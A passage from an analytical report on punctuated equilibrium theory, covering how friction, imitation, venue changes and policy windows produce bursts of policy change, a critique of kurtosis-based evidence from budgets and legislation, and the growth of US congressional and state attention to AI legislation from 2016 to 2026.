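The example follows the article's verbal account, in which the unanswered part of a signal "cumulates" and is added to the next one. But the printed formula bases the size of each response on the current signal alone. It would give responses of 0.40, 0.60, 0.20 and 2.00. The backlog would help trigger the burst but wouldn't make it larger. The verbal account fits the Social Security case better, since the 1950 law made up for ten years of inaction.

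Baumgartner and colleagues compare this process to an earthquake. Pressure pushes one plate against another, while friction holds them in place. When the plates finally slip, the size of the earthquake reflects the pressure that has built up, so even a large one doesn't require a sudden increase in force. Their data from three countries also show that changes are more uneven where decision costs are higher, as the theory predicts.

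A sandpile shows the same thing with a perfectly steady input. The physicist Per Bak studied the effect of dropping sand onto a pile one grain at a time. Most grains cause no movement or only a small slide, but occasionally one sets off a landslide. Jones and Baumgartner use this to show that large changes need no large immediate cause.

Political pressure is less dependable than pressure in the ground, though. Baumgartner gives the example of airlines, which organise well to influence policy while their passengers do not, an imbalance that can go uncorrected indefinitely. In the simulation, every neglected problem adds to the pressure on government, but in practice a problem does so only if somebody keeps raising it. A growing danger that no organised group raises may therefore produce no burst.

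### Imitation and other sources of bursts

Changes in American federal spending include even more tiny adjustments and even more extreme ones than the simulation produces. Jones and Baumgartner attribute this mainly to the simulation's lack of positive feedback, which occurs when one change makes further change in the same direction more likely. In a financial bubble, for example, a rising price attracts buyers who expect it to rise further. Negative feedback counteracts a change. A high price normally leads producers to supply more, which lowers the price again.

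Politicians can set off the same kind of process by copying one another. They do not have time to study every issue, so they treat what their colleagues are doing as a sign of what matters. *Policy Punctuations* notes that the structure of Congress limits how far the copying can spread, because Democrats and Republicans organise separately and may respond to different cues.

Politicians who copy one another can produce a burst of attention even without a backlog. *Why are policy agendas punctuated?* (Walgrave and Vliegenthart, 2010) illustrates this with two versions of the response to a hypothetical, spectacular traffic accident. In the first, officials review the statistics, realise that their safety policy has been inadequate for years, and make a large correction. In the second, policy has kept up with the problem reasonably well, but an opposition member asks the government about the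 accident, and members of other parties assume that the question points to something important and begin asking their own. The two bursts might look identical in the parliamentary record, but only the first corrects an old mistake. Copying can also keep an issue quiet, because politicians who see that nobody else is raising it may conclude that they have no reason to.

Whether friction or copying matters more depends partly on whether politicians need one another's consent. Any member can ask a question, so questions can spread quickly. Passing a law requires a majority, so other members can delay it. Walgrave and Vliegenthart expect competition to strengthen both processes, since rivals are less willing to compromise and more anxious not to miss a popular issue. They tested their account on weekly questions in the Belgian parliament and coverage by nine media outlets between 1993 and 2000,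 and found that both friction and copying contributed to the bursts. A sudden rise in questions about AI could therefore be due in large part to copying, and it would not show that the same politicians could agree on a law.

Budget rules can also create bursts. In a model by the political scientist John Padgett, which Jones and Baumgartner describe, a budget increase for a programme has to pass two tests. The chance of approval is p × k, where p is the probability that officials think the programme deserves the increase, and k is the probability that they find it acceptable in the current financial climate. If k is 0, even an excellent programme gets no increase. If k then rises to 0.5, a programme with a p of 0.8 has a 40% chance. Because k is the same for every programme, many programmes can receive overdue increases at once.

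### Changes of venue and description

In all these accounts, the same people in government deal with an issue throughout. Policy can also change because a different part of government takes the issue over. Political scientists call a body with the authority to make decisions on an issue a venue. For a long time, American tobacco policy was largely handled by the Department of Agriculture, which had close ties to growers. According to Baumgartner, the change came because health agencies asserted more control over the issue and supporters of the old policy lost power, not because the department gradually changed its mind about the health effects of smoking.

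A change of venue can remove much of the friction at once, because the new officials have different aims and no old policy to defend. It can also produce positive feedback, as when an early decision by a health agency attracts campaigners and journalists whose work makes a further decision easier. Baumgartner argues that venue changes have become more likely in the United States because the responsibilities of its agencies and committees increasingly overlap, so fewer have sole control of an issue.

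New officials often describe an issue in a new way, and a new description can bring in new officials. When American specialists discussed pesticides mainly as a way to grow more food, they treated information about environmental damage as irrelevant to farm policy. Once opponents presented pesticides as an environmental problem, the same information became a reason to act, and people outside agriculture had a claim to be involved. Baumgartner and colleagues similarly distinguish periods when the political process reinforces an existing policy from periods when people question its basic assumptions.

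Disputes over many issues are largely about what should count as a signal. The simulation cannot represent such disputes because its signal is a single number with a fixed meaning. A report that an AI system has written a working computer virus is a security problem to one committee and a sign of commercial progress to another. Which committee receives the report may affect the response as much as how alarming the report is.

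Important changes can also happen without a burst of public attention. Between 1960 and 1980, no-fault divorce went from almost nonexistent to standard across the United States. Baumgartner attributes this to a slowly changing consensus among legal professionals, with no great political battle and few front-page stories. Anyone tracking public attention would have had little warning of the change.

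### Policy windows

Friction and imitation help explain when governments act, but they are less useful for explaining what governments decide to do. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, addresses this by describing three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of the conditions that people have come to see as needing action. The policy stream contains the proposals that officials, academics and interest groups have been developing, often for years. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and the public mood.

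A policy window opens when the streams come together. A disaster might draw attention to a problem, or a new government might be looking for something to do. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" then try to present a proposal they may have been promoting for a long time as the answer. Windows usually close soon, because the government acts, fails to agree, or turns to something else. A group that starts work on its proposal when the window opens may well be too late.

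In the threshold model's simulation, a government that has passed the threshold always has a suitable response available. In Kingdon's account, it may have the will to act but no workable plan, or it may have a plan designed for an older problem. *Bounded rationality and policy agendas* similarly concludes that policymakers with limited attention will at best find a solution that is better than the nearby alternatives, and may never consider a much better one further away. How well a burst deals with a problem therefore depends on the quality of the proposals people prepared beforehand.

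An open window does not guarantee a decision either. Jones and Baumgartner say one existed for Social Security in the 1940s, when there was a recognised problem, a set of proposals, and the president's support. Congress did not act until 1950. Republicans objected to an expansion based on the need for wartime revenue, and the rest of the legislative process gave opponents many chances to delay.

### What happens after interest fades

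In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs divided the rise and fall of public interest into five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle. In the pre-problem stage, a bad situation exists and some experts are worried, but most people have not noticed. In the second stage, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a dramatic event draws public attention and people are confident that society can solve the problem.

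The confidence weakens in the third stage, as people realise that a solution may require financial sacrifices from large groups and changes to the social order, as Simonpoli (2023) explains on a London School of Economics blog. In the fourth stage interest declines. Some people become discouraged, others see a threat to their own position and prefer not to think about the issue, and others get bored. By then a newer issue has often reached the second stage and has a stronger claim on public attention. The final, post-problem stage is a long period of low interest with occasional revivals.

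Downs thought an issue was most likely to follow this course if it hurt a minority much more than everyone else, arose from arrangements that benefited many people or a powerful few, and soon stopped being exciting to watch. He also expected an issue that had been through the cycle to receive more attention afterwards than one that people had never discovered.

Public interest and government activity need not fall at the same rate. Legislators can pass a law or create an agency during the stage of enthusiasm, and neither disappears when the public loses interest. Agency staff have jobs to protect, and the people who benefit from a programme have a reason to defend it. Government attention can therefore be more than a show of concern. *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas* (Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones, 2006) says that a rise in government attention makes serious policy change more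 likely, and rejects an older view that politicians mostly give attention to issues they intend to do nothing about.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested how government activity changes after a peak. Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade, which came during or just after the period of greatest public concern. In areas that had peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. They concluded that activity declines from its peak but does not return to its earlier level.

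However, that conclusion is less secure because the periods are unequal in length. The "1930s" covers less than seven years, and the "1970s" runs until the middle of 1982. Dividing the counts by the number of years in each period gives a more mixed result for the five areas whose recorded activity was highest in the 1940s or 1960s.

| Policy area | Peak decade | Events a year before the peak decade | Events a year after it |
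|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity was higher after the peak than before it in three of the five areas and lower in two, and it didn't come close to stopping in any of them. Governments also often replaced organisations with new ones that had similar tasks. In commerce, such replacements made up 38% of events in the 1930s, when activity was at its highest, and 76% in the 1940s. This is fair evidence that governments are slow to drop an issue once they have set up organisations to deal with it. Counts by decade can't show whether governments took issues up any faster. That would require dating the first response to each problem.

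A major decision can even come after public attention has started to fall. In the 1990s the case of Marc Dutroux, who kidnapped and murdered children, caused one of the deepest political crises in recent Belgian history. Record numbers of people demonstrated in 1996 and 1997. Walgrave and Varone (2008) point out that the period of greatest attention brought no major policy change. Politicians agreed on a far-reaching reform of the police and the judiciary later, when media and public interest was clearly declining. Anyone predicting reform from the amount of news coverage would have expected it too early and given up before it came.

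## What decades of legislative and budget records show, and the objections

Simulations can show that limited attention and hard-to-reach decisions would produce bursts of change, but only records of what governments did can show whether this happens in practice. In the broadest test, Baumgartner and colleagues compared 32 records of elections, news coverage, parliamentary work and spending in the United States, Denmark and Belgium. They found uneven change everywhere and concluded that it becomes more uneven as an issue gets closer to a final decision. The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker, but the conclusion matters more for AI because a binding law comes near the end of the process.

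### Thirty-two records from three countries

The study has 13 American series, 7 Danish and 12 Belgian. Most of the American ones start in the late 1940s and run to 2002, while the Belgian ones cover only 1991 to 2000. For most series, researchers sorted every item, such as a bill, a hearing or a news story, into one of 19 topics in the United States, 24 in Denmark or 30 in Belgium. They then calculated the yearly percentage change in each topic's share of attention:

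change = (share this year − share last year) / share last year

If health accounts for 10% of hearings one year and 12% the next, the change is 20%. Elections and budgets needed different units, so the researchers measured elections by swings in the vote and budgets by percentage changes in spending.

Baumgartner and colleagues tested two hypotheses. The general punctuation hypothesis is that every distribution will have a higher kurtosis than the normal distribution. The progressive friction hypothesis is that kurtosis will rise from inputs (elections and news) to policy processes (questions, hearings, bills and laws) and again to budgets, because decisions become harder to make at each stage. A newspaper can easily change the subject, but a committee chair has to plan a hearing, an American statute needs majorities in both houses of Congress, and a budget is settled only after long negotiations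 among many people.

| American series | Stage | Number of changes | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bills | Policy process | 912 | 0.21 |
| Statutes | Policy process | 1,007 | 0.25 |
| *New York Times* stories | Input | 1,072 | 0.28 |
| House hearings | Policy process | 1,091 | 0.33 |
| Budget authority, 62 spending categories | Budget | 3,106 | 0.48 |
| Total federal outlays | Budget | 187 | 0.54 |

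All six scores are well above the normal distribution's 0.123, as the first hypothesis predicts. The scores fit the second hypothesis less well, because statutes score below hearings and news stories even though passing a law is harder than holding a hearing or printing a story.

### How much depends on budgets

Averaging the published scores by stage shows where the rise in L-kurtosis comes from.

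| Country | Inputs | Policy processes | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Belgium | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

The Danish figure for inputs uses a score of 0.25 for radio news, on the assumption that the published score, .025, is a misprint. Baumgartner and colleagues state that every series scores higher than a normal distribution, and .025 would be lower.

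L-kurtosis does not rise between inputs and policy processes in the United States, and it rises only slightly in Denmark and Belgium. It is far higher for budgets in all three countries, so the claim that friction increases along the policy cycle rests mostly on budgets. Ordinary kurtosis supports the claim better, with American averages of about 12 for inputs, 29 for policy processes and 61 for budgets. But one series, Senate bills, has a kurtosis of 66.00 and an L-kurtosis of only 0.23, which suggests that a few extreme years produced the high figure. Baumgartner and colleagues themselves consider L-kurtosis the most accurate single indicator.

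Chance could explain some of the disorder in the American scores. In simulations by Kaplaner and Steinebach, L-kurtosis had a standard deviation of 0.03 in samples of 250 from a heavy-tailed distribution. In samples of about 1,000 it would be roughly half that, provided the changes are independent. The gap of 0.03 between statutes and news stories could then easily be due to chance. The gap of 0.08 between statutes and House hearings is nearly four times its standard error, so it is much harder to attribute to chance. The Belgian series mostly have fewer than 300 changes each, so differences of a few hundredths between them mean little.

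Another possible reason is that Congress passes so few laws on each topic that the yearly counts are noisy. Over the half-century after 1948, it passed about 18 laws per topic each year, while the House held about 42 hearings per topic. Even if the underlying rates never changed, chance alone would typically move a count of 18 by about a third from one year to the next, and a count of 42 by about a fifth. These moderate random changes would tend to lower the score for statutes and might hide some of the friction in lawmaking.

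Budgets may look more punctuated for reasons other than the difficulty of reaching a decision. Most spending programmes continue from year to year, so a budget starts from last year's figure, while a count of new laws starts from zero. A spending line would therefore look steadier than a count of laws even if Congress found both equally hard to change. The series for total outlays tracks the size of the whole federal budget since 1800, with one observation a year, so wars probably account for some of its largest changes.

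The statute score is more relevant to AI than the budget score, because rules about testing, disclosure or liability are laws, not budget lines. The American record shows that lawmaking is uneven, but not that it is more uneven than the hearings and news coverage that come before it.

### A second way to measure punctuation

In *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) had already noticed that statutes did not fit the expected order. They studied more than 300,000 observations of American elections, news, lawmaking and budgets, and of daily returns on the Dow Jones share index over a century. Average kurtosis rose from 6.37 for inputs to 22.84 for policy processes and 72.42 for budgets. Among the policy processes, however, statutes scored lower than hearings, and presidential executive orders scored lower than news stories.

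Jones and colleagues therefore ran another test, plotting how many changes exceeded each size and fitting a curve to the result. An exponential curve fitted best for everything except budgets. On such a curve, the number of changes above a given size falls by the same proportion with each equal increase in size. A flatter slope means large changes are more common.

| American series | Kurtosis | Slope for increases |
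|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* stories | 10.18 | −0.885 |
| Senate hearings | 28.42 | −0.647 |
| House hearings | 29.28 | −0.575 |
| Executive orders | 9.75 | −0.507 |
| Statutes | 23.81 | −0.448 |

The slopes of the series fall in exactly the order the theory predicts, with news at one end and statutes at the other. Jones and colleagues take this as support for progressive friction.

But the slope and kurtosis measure different things. A symmetric two-sided exponential distribution has a kurtosis of 6 and an L-kurtosis of about 0.236 whatever its slope. A flatter slope stretches the whole distribution, so small changes grow along with large ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an exponential system gets more large changes only by giving up some stability, and that the central peak for statutes is less pronounced than for other series. The L-kurtosis for statutes, 0.25, is also close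 to the exponential value. It may be more accurate to say that the topics of American lawmaking change a lot from year to year, with some very large increases, than that lawmaking stands still for long periods and then jumps.

The pattern may also have changed. In *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking*, Lewallen (2024) examined public laws from 1949 to 2022 and found that since 1995 small changes have become less common, and moderate and very large ones more common. Lewallen attributes this mainly to growing partisan conflict within congressional committees. A distribution that pools all years since the 1940s therefore describes a Congress that was, on average, more incremental than the one now considering AI.

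### Budgets in other countries

The evidence for punctuated budgets is much more consistent. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, a 2009 study by Bryan Jones and others found that every budget series it examined followed a power law. The study covered national budgets in the United States, France, Germany, Britain, Canada, Denmark and Belgium, as well as the budgets of Danish local governments and American states.

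In a power law, the number of changes of at least size x is proportional to x raised to a negative power. Each doubling of x reduces that number by the same proportion, so very large changes remain fairly common. For increases in American budget authority, Jones and colleagues estimated an exponent of −0.924. If that held across the whole range, increases of 50% or more would be 23% as common as increases of 10% or more. For cuts, they estimated an exponent of −1.525, which would make the figure 9%.

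Governments thus seem to expand programmes in larger bursts than they cut them. Jones and colleagues describe governments rushing to take on new responsibilities and later withdrawing more cautiously, possibly because a programme's beneficiaries can slow its decline. Some of the difference is arithmetic, since a programme that doubles and then returns to its old size records a rise of 100% and a fall of only 50%. When Jones and colleagues measured changes in each topic's share of the agenda instead of its raw count, increases and decreases looked roughly symmetrical. Baumgartner and colleagues also used shares but still found that large decreases were rarer than large increases, so the asymmetry is probably real but smaller than the raw counts suggest.

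War doesn't fully explain bursts in spending, at least in France. When a study of French budgets since 1820, which Baumgartner and colleagues also describe, left out periods of war and foreign occupation, kurtosis fell somewhat but remained high. Changes of government don't explain most bursts either, at least in Britain. The British government announces its plans for the coming session in the Queen's Speech, and only six of the 27 largest shifts in the speech's priorities came in a new government's first year.

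### Whether the signals were steady

If the problems governments face are at least as heavy-tailed as their policy changes, the record of those changes doesn't show that governments respond disproportionately. Nobody has a complete record of the problems, so Baumgartner and colleagues argue from the central limit theorem. They reason that a national government faces thousands of mostly unrelated problems, some improving while others worsen, so changes in their combined severity should follow a normal distribution.

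The weak point is the word "combined", because the theorem applies to an average across many independent series. The researchers instead pool the separate changes for every topic and year in one histogram. Each topic covers many problems, so its own changes might still be roughly normal. But some topics and years are more turbulent than others, and pooling normal changes with different variances produces heavy tails even without friction.

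Desmarais (2019), in *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking*, argues formally that the usual assumptions imply normally distributed inputs only if the variance of the inputs stays constant over time. Desmarais then examined a major opinion-survey question, a plausible input to policy, and found that its variance changed over time.

A hypothetical government that responds to every signal in exact proportion, with no friction, threshold or backlog, shows how much this could matter. Suppose the signals are normally distributed within each year, with a standard deviation of 1 in nine years out of ten and 5 in the tenth. The government's policy changes would still have a kurtosis of about 16.5 and an L-kurtosis of about 0.32, which is higher than the L-kurtosis for American statutes and almost as high as that for House hearings.

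Baumgartner and colleagues reply that their main comparison does not require normally distributed inputs. They argue that every institution in a country faces the same society, so differences between its hearings, laws and budgets must come from the institutions. This is a reasonable explanation of the gap between budgets and everything else, but it does not answer the objection to the more basic claim that a high score for any one institution shows disproportionate response. It also assumes that each institution takes in the same information, although they accept that the media, parties and campaigners make signals uneven before governments react to them.

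Belgian television news shows how uneven those signals can be. Its L-kurtosis was 0.31, higher than that of Belgian laws, even though a broadcaster can change its subject every evening. The four channels in the study covered such similar issues that their coverage correlated at more than 0.9. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that friction is only part of the explanation, since imitation also produces bursts. Jones and colleagues likewise warn that distributions are a poor way to separate the two causes.

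Comparing government activity with a direct measure of what the public wants provides better evidence for friction. A 2006 paper by Baumgartner and colleagues matched American policy records to Gallup polls that asked people to name the country's most important problem. Policy reflected public priorities more clearly where decisions were easier to make. This result does not depend on normally distributed inputs, and it supports the idea that friction weakens the link between a signal and a response. It is weaker evidence of how large the eventual response will be.

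### What kurtosis can miss

High kurtosis is also weaker evidence of stability than early researchers assumed, because a distribution can have heavy tails without an unusual number of tiny changes. *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two distributions that have the same L-kurtosis of 0.15 but very different variances. The government with the higher variance makes much larger changes in an ordinary year than the other does.

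The Gini coefficient, which Kaplaner and Steinebach favour, is more precise than L-kurtosis. L-kurtosis would need about twice as many observations to reach a similar standard deviation, and about seven times as many to be as precise relative to its average. But the two measures correlated at 0.9 in simulations, so the large gap between budgets and other series would probably remain if the Gini coefficient were used instead. The switch would help most in judging the small differences among statutes, hearings and news.

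Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues instead estimate separately the typical size of changes and how extreme the largest ones are. They studied social, environmental and morality policy (abortion, euthanasia, pornography and prostitution) in 13 European countries between 1980 and the early 2010s. They counted the combinations of policy targets and instruments in force, rather than money or attention. For example, if the possible targets are carbon monoxide from cars and from factories, and the possible instruments are taxes and limits, there are four combinations, and a government that uses two of them has a portfolio of 50%. The measure does not include how strict a rule is, so raising a tax tenfold would not count as a change.

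They then compared ordinary years with economic crises, which they defined as full years of negative growth. There were 45 of these, about 12% of all country-years. After a crisis, the variance of policy change fell by 58% in social policy, 67% in environmental policy and 83% in morality policy. The few large changes that occurred became more extreme in social and environmental policy, but not clearly in morality policy.

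This is hard to reconcile with any simple theory that crises cause bursts. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues explain it by limited attention. A recession takes up leaders' time, and policy in other fields goes back to small adjustments by specialists. A reform gets through only if its supporters can present it as part of the response to the recession, as the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder did with the Hartz IV changes to unemployment benefits. A shortage of money could have a similar effect, but the results held after the researchers controlled for public debt and strict budget rules. An unrelated recession could therefore reduce attention to an issue such as AI safety, while supporters of AI as a source of growth would find it easier to be heard.

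Pressure for change can also fail to produce a burst. Michael Givel's 2006 study of tobacco policy in American states found no punctuation, despite a strong campaign by health advocates against the industry. The theory allows for such cases, since Baumgartner and colleagues say that reaching the agenda is necessary for a major change but does not guarantee one. But a theory compatible with both outcomes needs to specify in advance when each will happen, and change distributions can't do that. Case studies do not fill this gap well either. Kuhlmann and van der Heijden credit the theory with adding a great deal to knowledge of particular cases, but their review of the published research, *What Is Known about Punctuated Equilibrium Theory?*, found that most studies apply it selectively.

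### Why these records cannot date a burst on AI

Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge the limit that matters most for AI, which is that their argument for normally distributed inputs "does not apply to limited data series or series from a single policy area". Extreme weather can dominate Danish farm policy for years, and a war can dominate American defence policy. Such shocks may partly cancel out across a whole government, but not within one field. A burst of AI legislation might therefore be a proportionate response to an unusually eventful year, and its size alone would not be evidence of friction.

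A single topic also produces too few observations. Jones and colleagues pooled all topics partly because no individual policy had a long enough record. Kaplaner and Steinebach treat 250 changes as a typical sample. One topic would take 250 years to provide that many with annual data and about 21 years with monthly data, but monthly counts of laws or hearings on one topic would be mostly zeros and small numbers.

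A burst of attention to AI may also not appear in the existing records, because AI hearings can fall under commerce, defence, education or civil rights. Suppose the House holds 2 hearings on AI one year and 20 the next, and the 18 extra hearings are spread evenly over six topics that each had about 40 hearings. Attention to AI has risen tenfold, but each topic grows by only about 7.5%, which would count as a small adjustment.

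Change distributions omit dates, so they also cannot be used to tell a long run of instability from scattered bursts. Jones and colleagues checked their series and thought such runs were uncommon, but they did not study each case. They compare their method to earthquake research, in which scientists can describe how often large earthquakes happen but cannot predict a particular one.

Baumgartner and colleagues argue that the threshold for action depends on what else is on the agenda, which also makes it difficult to predict a response from a problem's severity. A modest problem may get attention in a quiet period. The threshold can be even lower if leaders are already dealing with a related subject, as it was for many security measures during the American "war on terror". A far more serious problem may get no response during a war or an economic crisis, or under a government whose voters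 care about other things.

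## AI on legislative agendas from 2016 to 2026

Records on AI cover about ten years, which is enough to compare attention, bills and laws. The most detailed counts come from the United States, where congressional attention to AI rose abruptly in 2023 and was still high in 2025. In the states, the number of AI bills grew about twice as fast in 2025 as the number of AI laws.

### Witnesses before Congress

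The *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, counts 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The number grew by an average of 29% a year between 2017 and 2022, then rose more than sevenfold in 2023. The timing fits the release to the general public, in late 2022, of generative AI tools, which produce text or images on request.

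The witness count doesn't measure the share of Congress's time spent on AI, because a hearing with eight witnesses adds eight times as much to the count as a hearing with one. The calendar may also have exaggerated the rise, since 2022 was an election year, when Congress tends to hold fewer hearings. Neither point is likely to explain a sevenfold increase. The count fell by 22% between 2023 and 2025, which are easier to compare because each was the first year of a two-year Congress.

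The mix of witnesses has changed too. Industry's share rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–2018 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while the government's share fell from 35% to 10% and academics' share fell from 26% to 15%. Most of the rest came from nonprofits and other civil society groups. Companies know the most about the newest AI systems, so their testimony may be better informed, but they also have a commercial interest in how Congress uses it.

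### Bills and laws in the states

State legislatures have been much more active than Congress. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, MultiState, a company that tracks bills for clients, reports fewer than 200 AI-related state bills for 2023. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives the figures for 2024 and 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State bills introduced | 634 | 1,208 | +91% |
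| State laws enacted | 99 | 144 | +45% |
| Laws as a share of bills | 15.6% | 11.9% | −3.7 points |

Legislators introduced 574 more bills in 2025 than in 2024 but passed only 45 more laws, or about 8 for every 100 additional bills.

The latest total for 2026 comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), whose tracker had counted 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted by late November (Niparko, 2026, *AI Regulation in 2026*). A third tracker, at New York University, had counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025 (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

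That gap of 12 laws may not have lasted. In 2025, 38 of the 159 laws on Brennen's count came after 1 July, and California had not yet enacted any at the time of the 2026 count. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that by mid-September the governor had signed several AI bills and others awaited a decision. The number of states that had enacted an AI law by July fell more sharply, from 39 in 2025 to 29 in 2026, although 10 of the 21 states without one were still in session. Brennen thinks federal efforts to block state AI laws may have discouraged some states.

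### Why the trackers disagree

There is no standard definition of an AI bill. Stanford HAI counts a state law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". MultiState also includes self-driving vehicles, facial recognition, study committees and budget items. Brennen counts laws on data centres separately. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI.

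| Source | Bills in 2025 | Laws in 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | AI in a broad sense, including related technologies |
| Stanford HAI | – | 150 | Laws with "artificial intelligence" in the final text |
| Brennen | – | 159 | AI laws, with 37 data centre laws counted separately |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | – | Bills that could affect private-sector AI |

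The three totals for laws are within about 10% of one another. This is partly luck, because a broad definition and a search for one phrase will pick out different laws. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the 2025 total for laws at only about 100. The totals for bills differ almost sixfold.

The definition matters just as much within one state. CAID (2026), which runs another tracker, lists 108 AI-related bills in Colorado between 2021 and early 2026, but AI was the main subject of only 38. Totals also depend on the date. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) listed 1,136 bills and 136 laws as of 21 November 2025. According to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), NCSL's tracker showed just over 800 bills for 2026 in March, roughly half its November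 total.

Combining two trackers can therefore create a false trend. On NCSL's figures, the number of laws in 2026 was 18.2% of the number of bills, compared with MultiState's 11.9% for 2025. This apparent sharp recovery in AI bills' chances of becoming law could be due entirely to the two organisations counting different things.

### What the falling share of laws says about friction

Friction would produce a fall like the one between 2024 and 2025, because one legislator can introduce a bill but many have to agree to pass it. When interest in a subject rises quickly, legislators can introduce bills faster than they can negotiate over them.

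The legislative calendar is another possible explanation. Most states have two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years. MultiState reports that 23 of the 44 states that entered the second year of a session in 2026 let unfinished bills carry over from 2025. In those states, a bill introduced in 2025 could become law in 2026 and not count toward the 2025 total of laws. This would tend to lower the share of bills enacted in the first year of a session, even if legislators were equally willing to pass bills in both years. Two years of data are not enough to separate this effect from a real increase in friction.

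Duplicate bills could also lower the share that becomes law. If five members introduce similar bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), the legislature needs to pass only one. The other four fail, but the legislature has still acted on the problem. AI bills also don't seem to face unusual resistance, since MultiState says that less than 15% of all state bills become law on average.

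The comparison does not test the progressive friction hypothesis either, which is about how uneven yearly changes are, not what share of bills pass. The number of laws also rose 45% within a year, which is hard to describe as gridlock.

Friction may have had more effect on the content of the laws than on their number. MultiState sorted the 144 laws of 2025 by what they require:

| Type of law | Number | Share |
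|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on deepfakes | 67 | 46% |
| Specific mandates on private AI developers or users of AI | 28 | 20% |
| No mandate, such as a law creating a study committee | 27 | 19% |
| Mandates only on the public sector | 22 | 15% |

Legislators passed about one law placing specific duties on private AI developers or businesses that use AI for every 43 bills they introduced. Only two of the 144, in California and New York, set safety rules for developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Texas passed a widely discussed AI act in 2025 after removing most of the duties it would have placed on private companies. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by algorithms in 2024, then postponed it and later cut it back. A tracker would count either law as one, whether in its original or weaker version.

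### National laws and executive action

The G20 economies had no AI laws on record in 2016. By the end of 2025, Stanford HAI counted 25 in the United States, 17 in South Korea, 10 each in Japan and France, and 9 in Italy. The count comes from automated searches of legislative websites for terms such as "machine learning", followed by AI-based analysis and manual checks (Our World in Data, 2026, *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016*). A large act with many AI provisions counts as one law.

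This method favours countries that regulate through statutes. The count includes only one Chinese law, although China's regulators issued mandatory labelling rules for AI-generated content in March 2025. The European Union's AI Act, probably the most far-reaching AI law anywhere, is not in the ranking, which lists only individual countries.

Congress considered 107 AI bills in 2024, by MultiState's count. The best-known federal AI statute so far is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours after a person shown in them reports that they did not consent. In June 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) described Congress as stalled on AI regulation. By late September, the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity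 costs, according to *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026).

Federal agencies and the president have done much more than Congress. Stanford HAI recorded one AI-related federal regulation in 2016 and 58 in 2025, of which 28 came from the Executive Office of the President. Executive action faces less friction because a president can sign an order without a vote, though a successor can undo it just as easily. The 2025 total includes an order replacing the Biden administration's main AI order and another aimed at limiting state AI laws, so the increase partly reflects deregulation.

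### Whether the record fits punctuated equilibrium

The 2023 rise in witnesses looks like a burst. Attention grew slowly from a very low level for five years, then multiplied within months of a visible event. But the record is too short to establish this pattern statistically.

The yearly counts from 2017 to 2025 give only eight changes, so their kurtosis cannot exceed about 6.1, which it reaches only if seven changes are identical and one is different. AI hearings therefore could not have matched the kurtosis of 29.28 for House hearings on all topics, however suddenly attention had changed. L-kurtosis has the opposite problem, because a single unusual year among seven identical ones would give it its maximum value of 1.

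The number of state AI laws rose from fewer than 10 in 2020 to 150 in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, with no single clear break. The number of state AI bills at least tripled between 2023 and 2024 and then nearly doubled. On their own, these counts are consistent with either a slow burst, in which legislators in one state copied those in another, or a steady response to a problem that kept growing.

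Attention has also lasted longer than Downs's issue-attention cycle might suggest. Despite the fall after 2023, there were still more than five times as many witnesses in 2025 as in 2022. One possible reason is that committees and their staff keep working on an issue once they take it up, as Peters and Hogwood found for federal organisations. Another is that AI kept improving and making news. It is impossible to tell how much attention would have remained if progress had stopped in 2023.

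### Which AI issues get the attention

Between 2017 and 2025, 113 witnesses in Congress spoke about general questions of governing AI, and 74 spoke about national security and defence. In the House, where the subject totals add up to 283 witnesses, 20 spoke about risks to users and their rights, fewer than spoke about finance and the economy (36), research (30) or modernising government (29). The Senate heard nearly as many witnesses as the House on general governance, but only 3 on finance.

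State legislators have concentrated on uses of AI that affect their constituents directly. In 2026 the most active area was companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. By July, according to Brennen, legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists almost 100 chatbot bills, and Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts close to 100 in 34 states.

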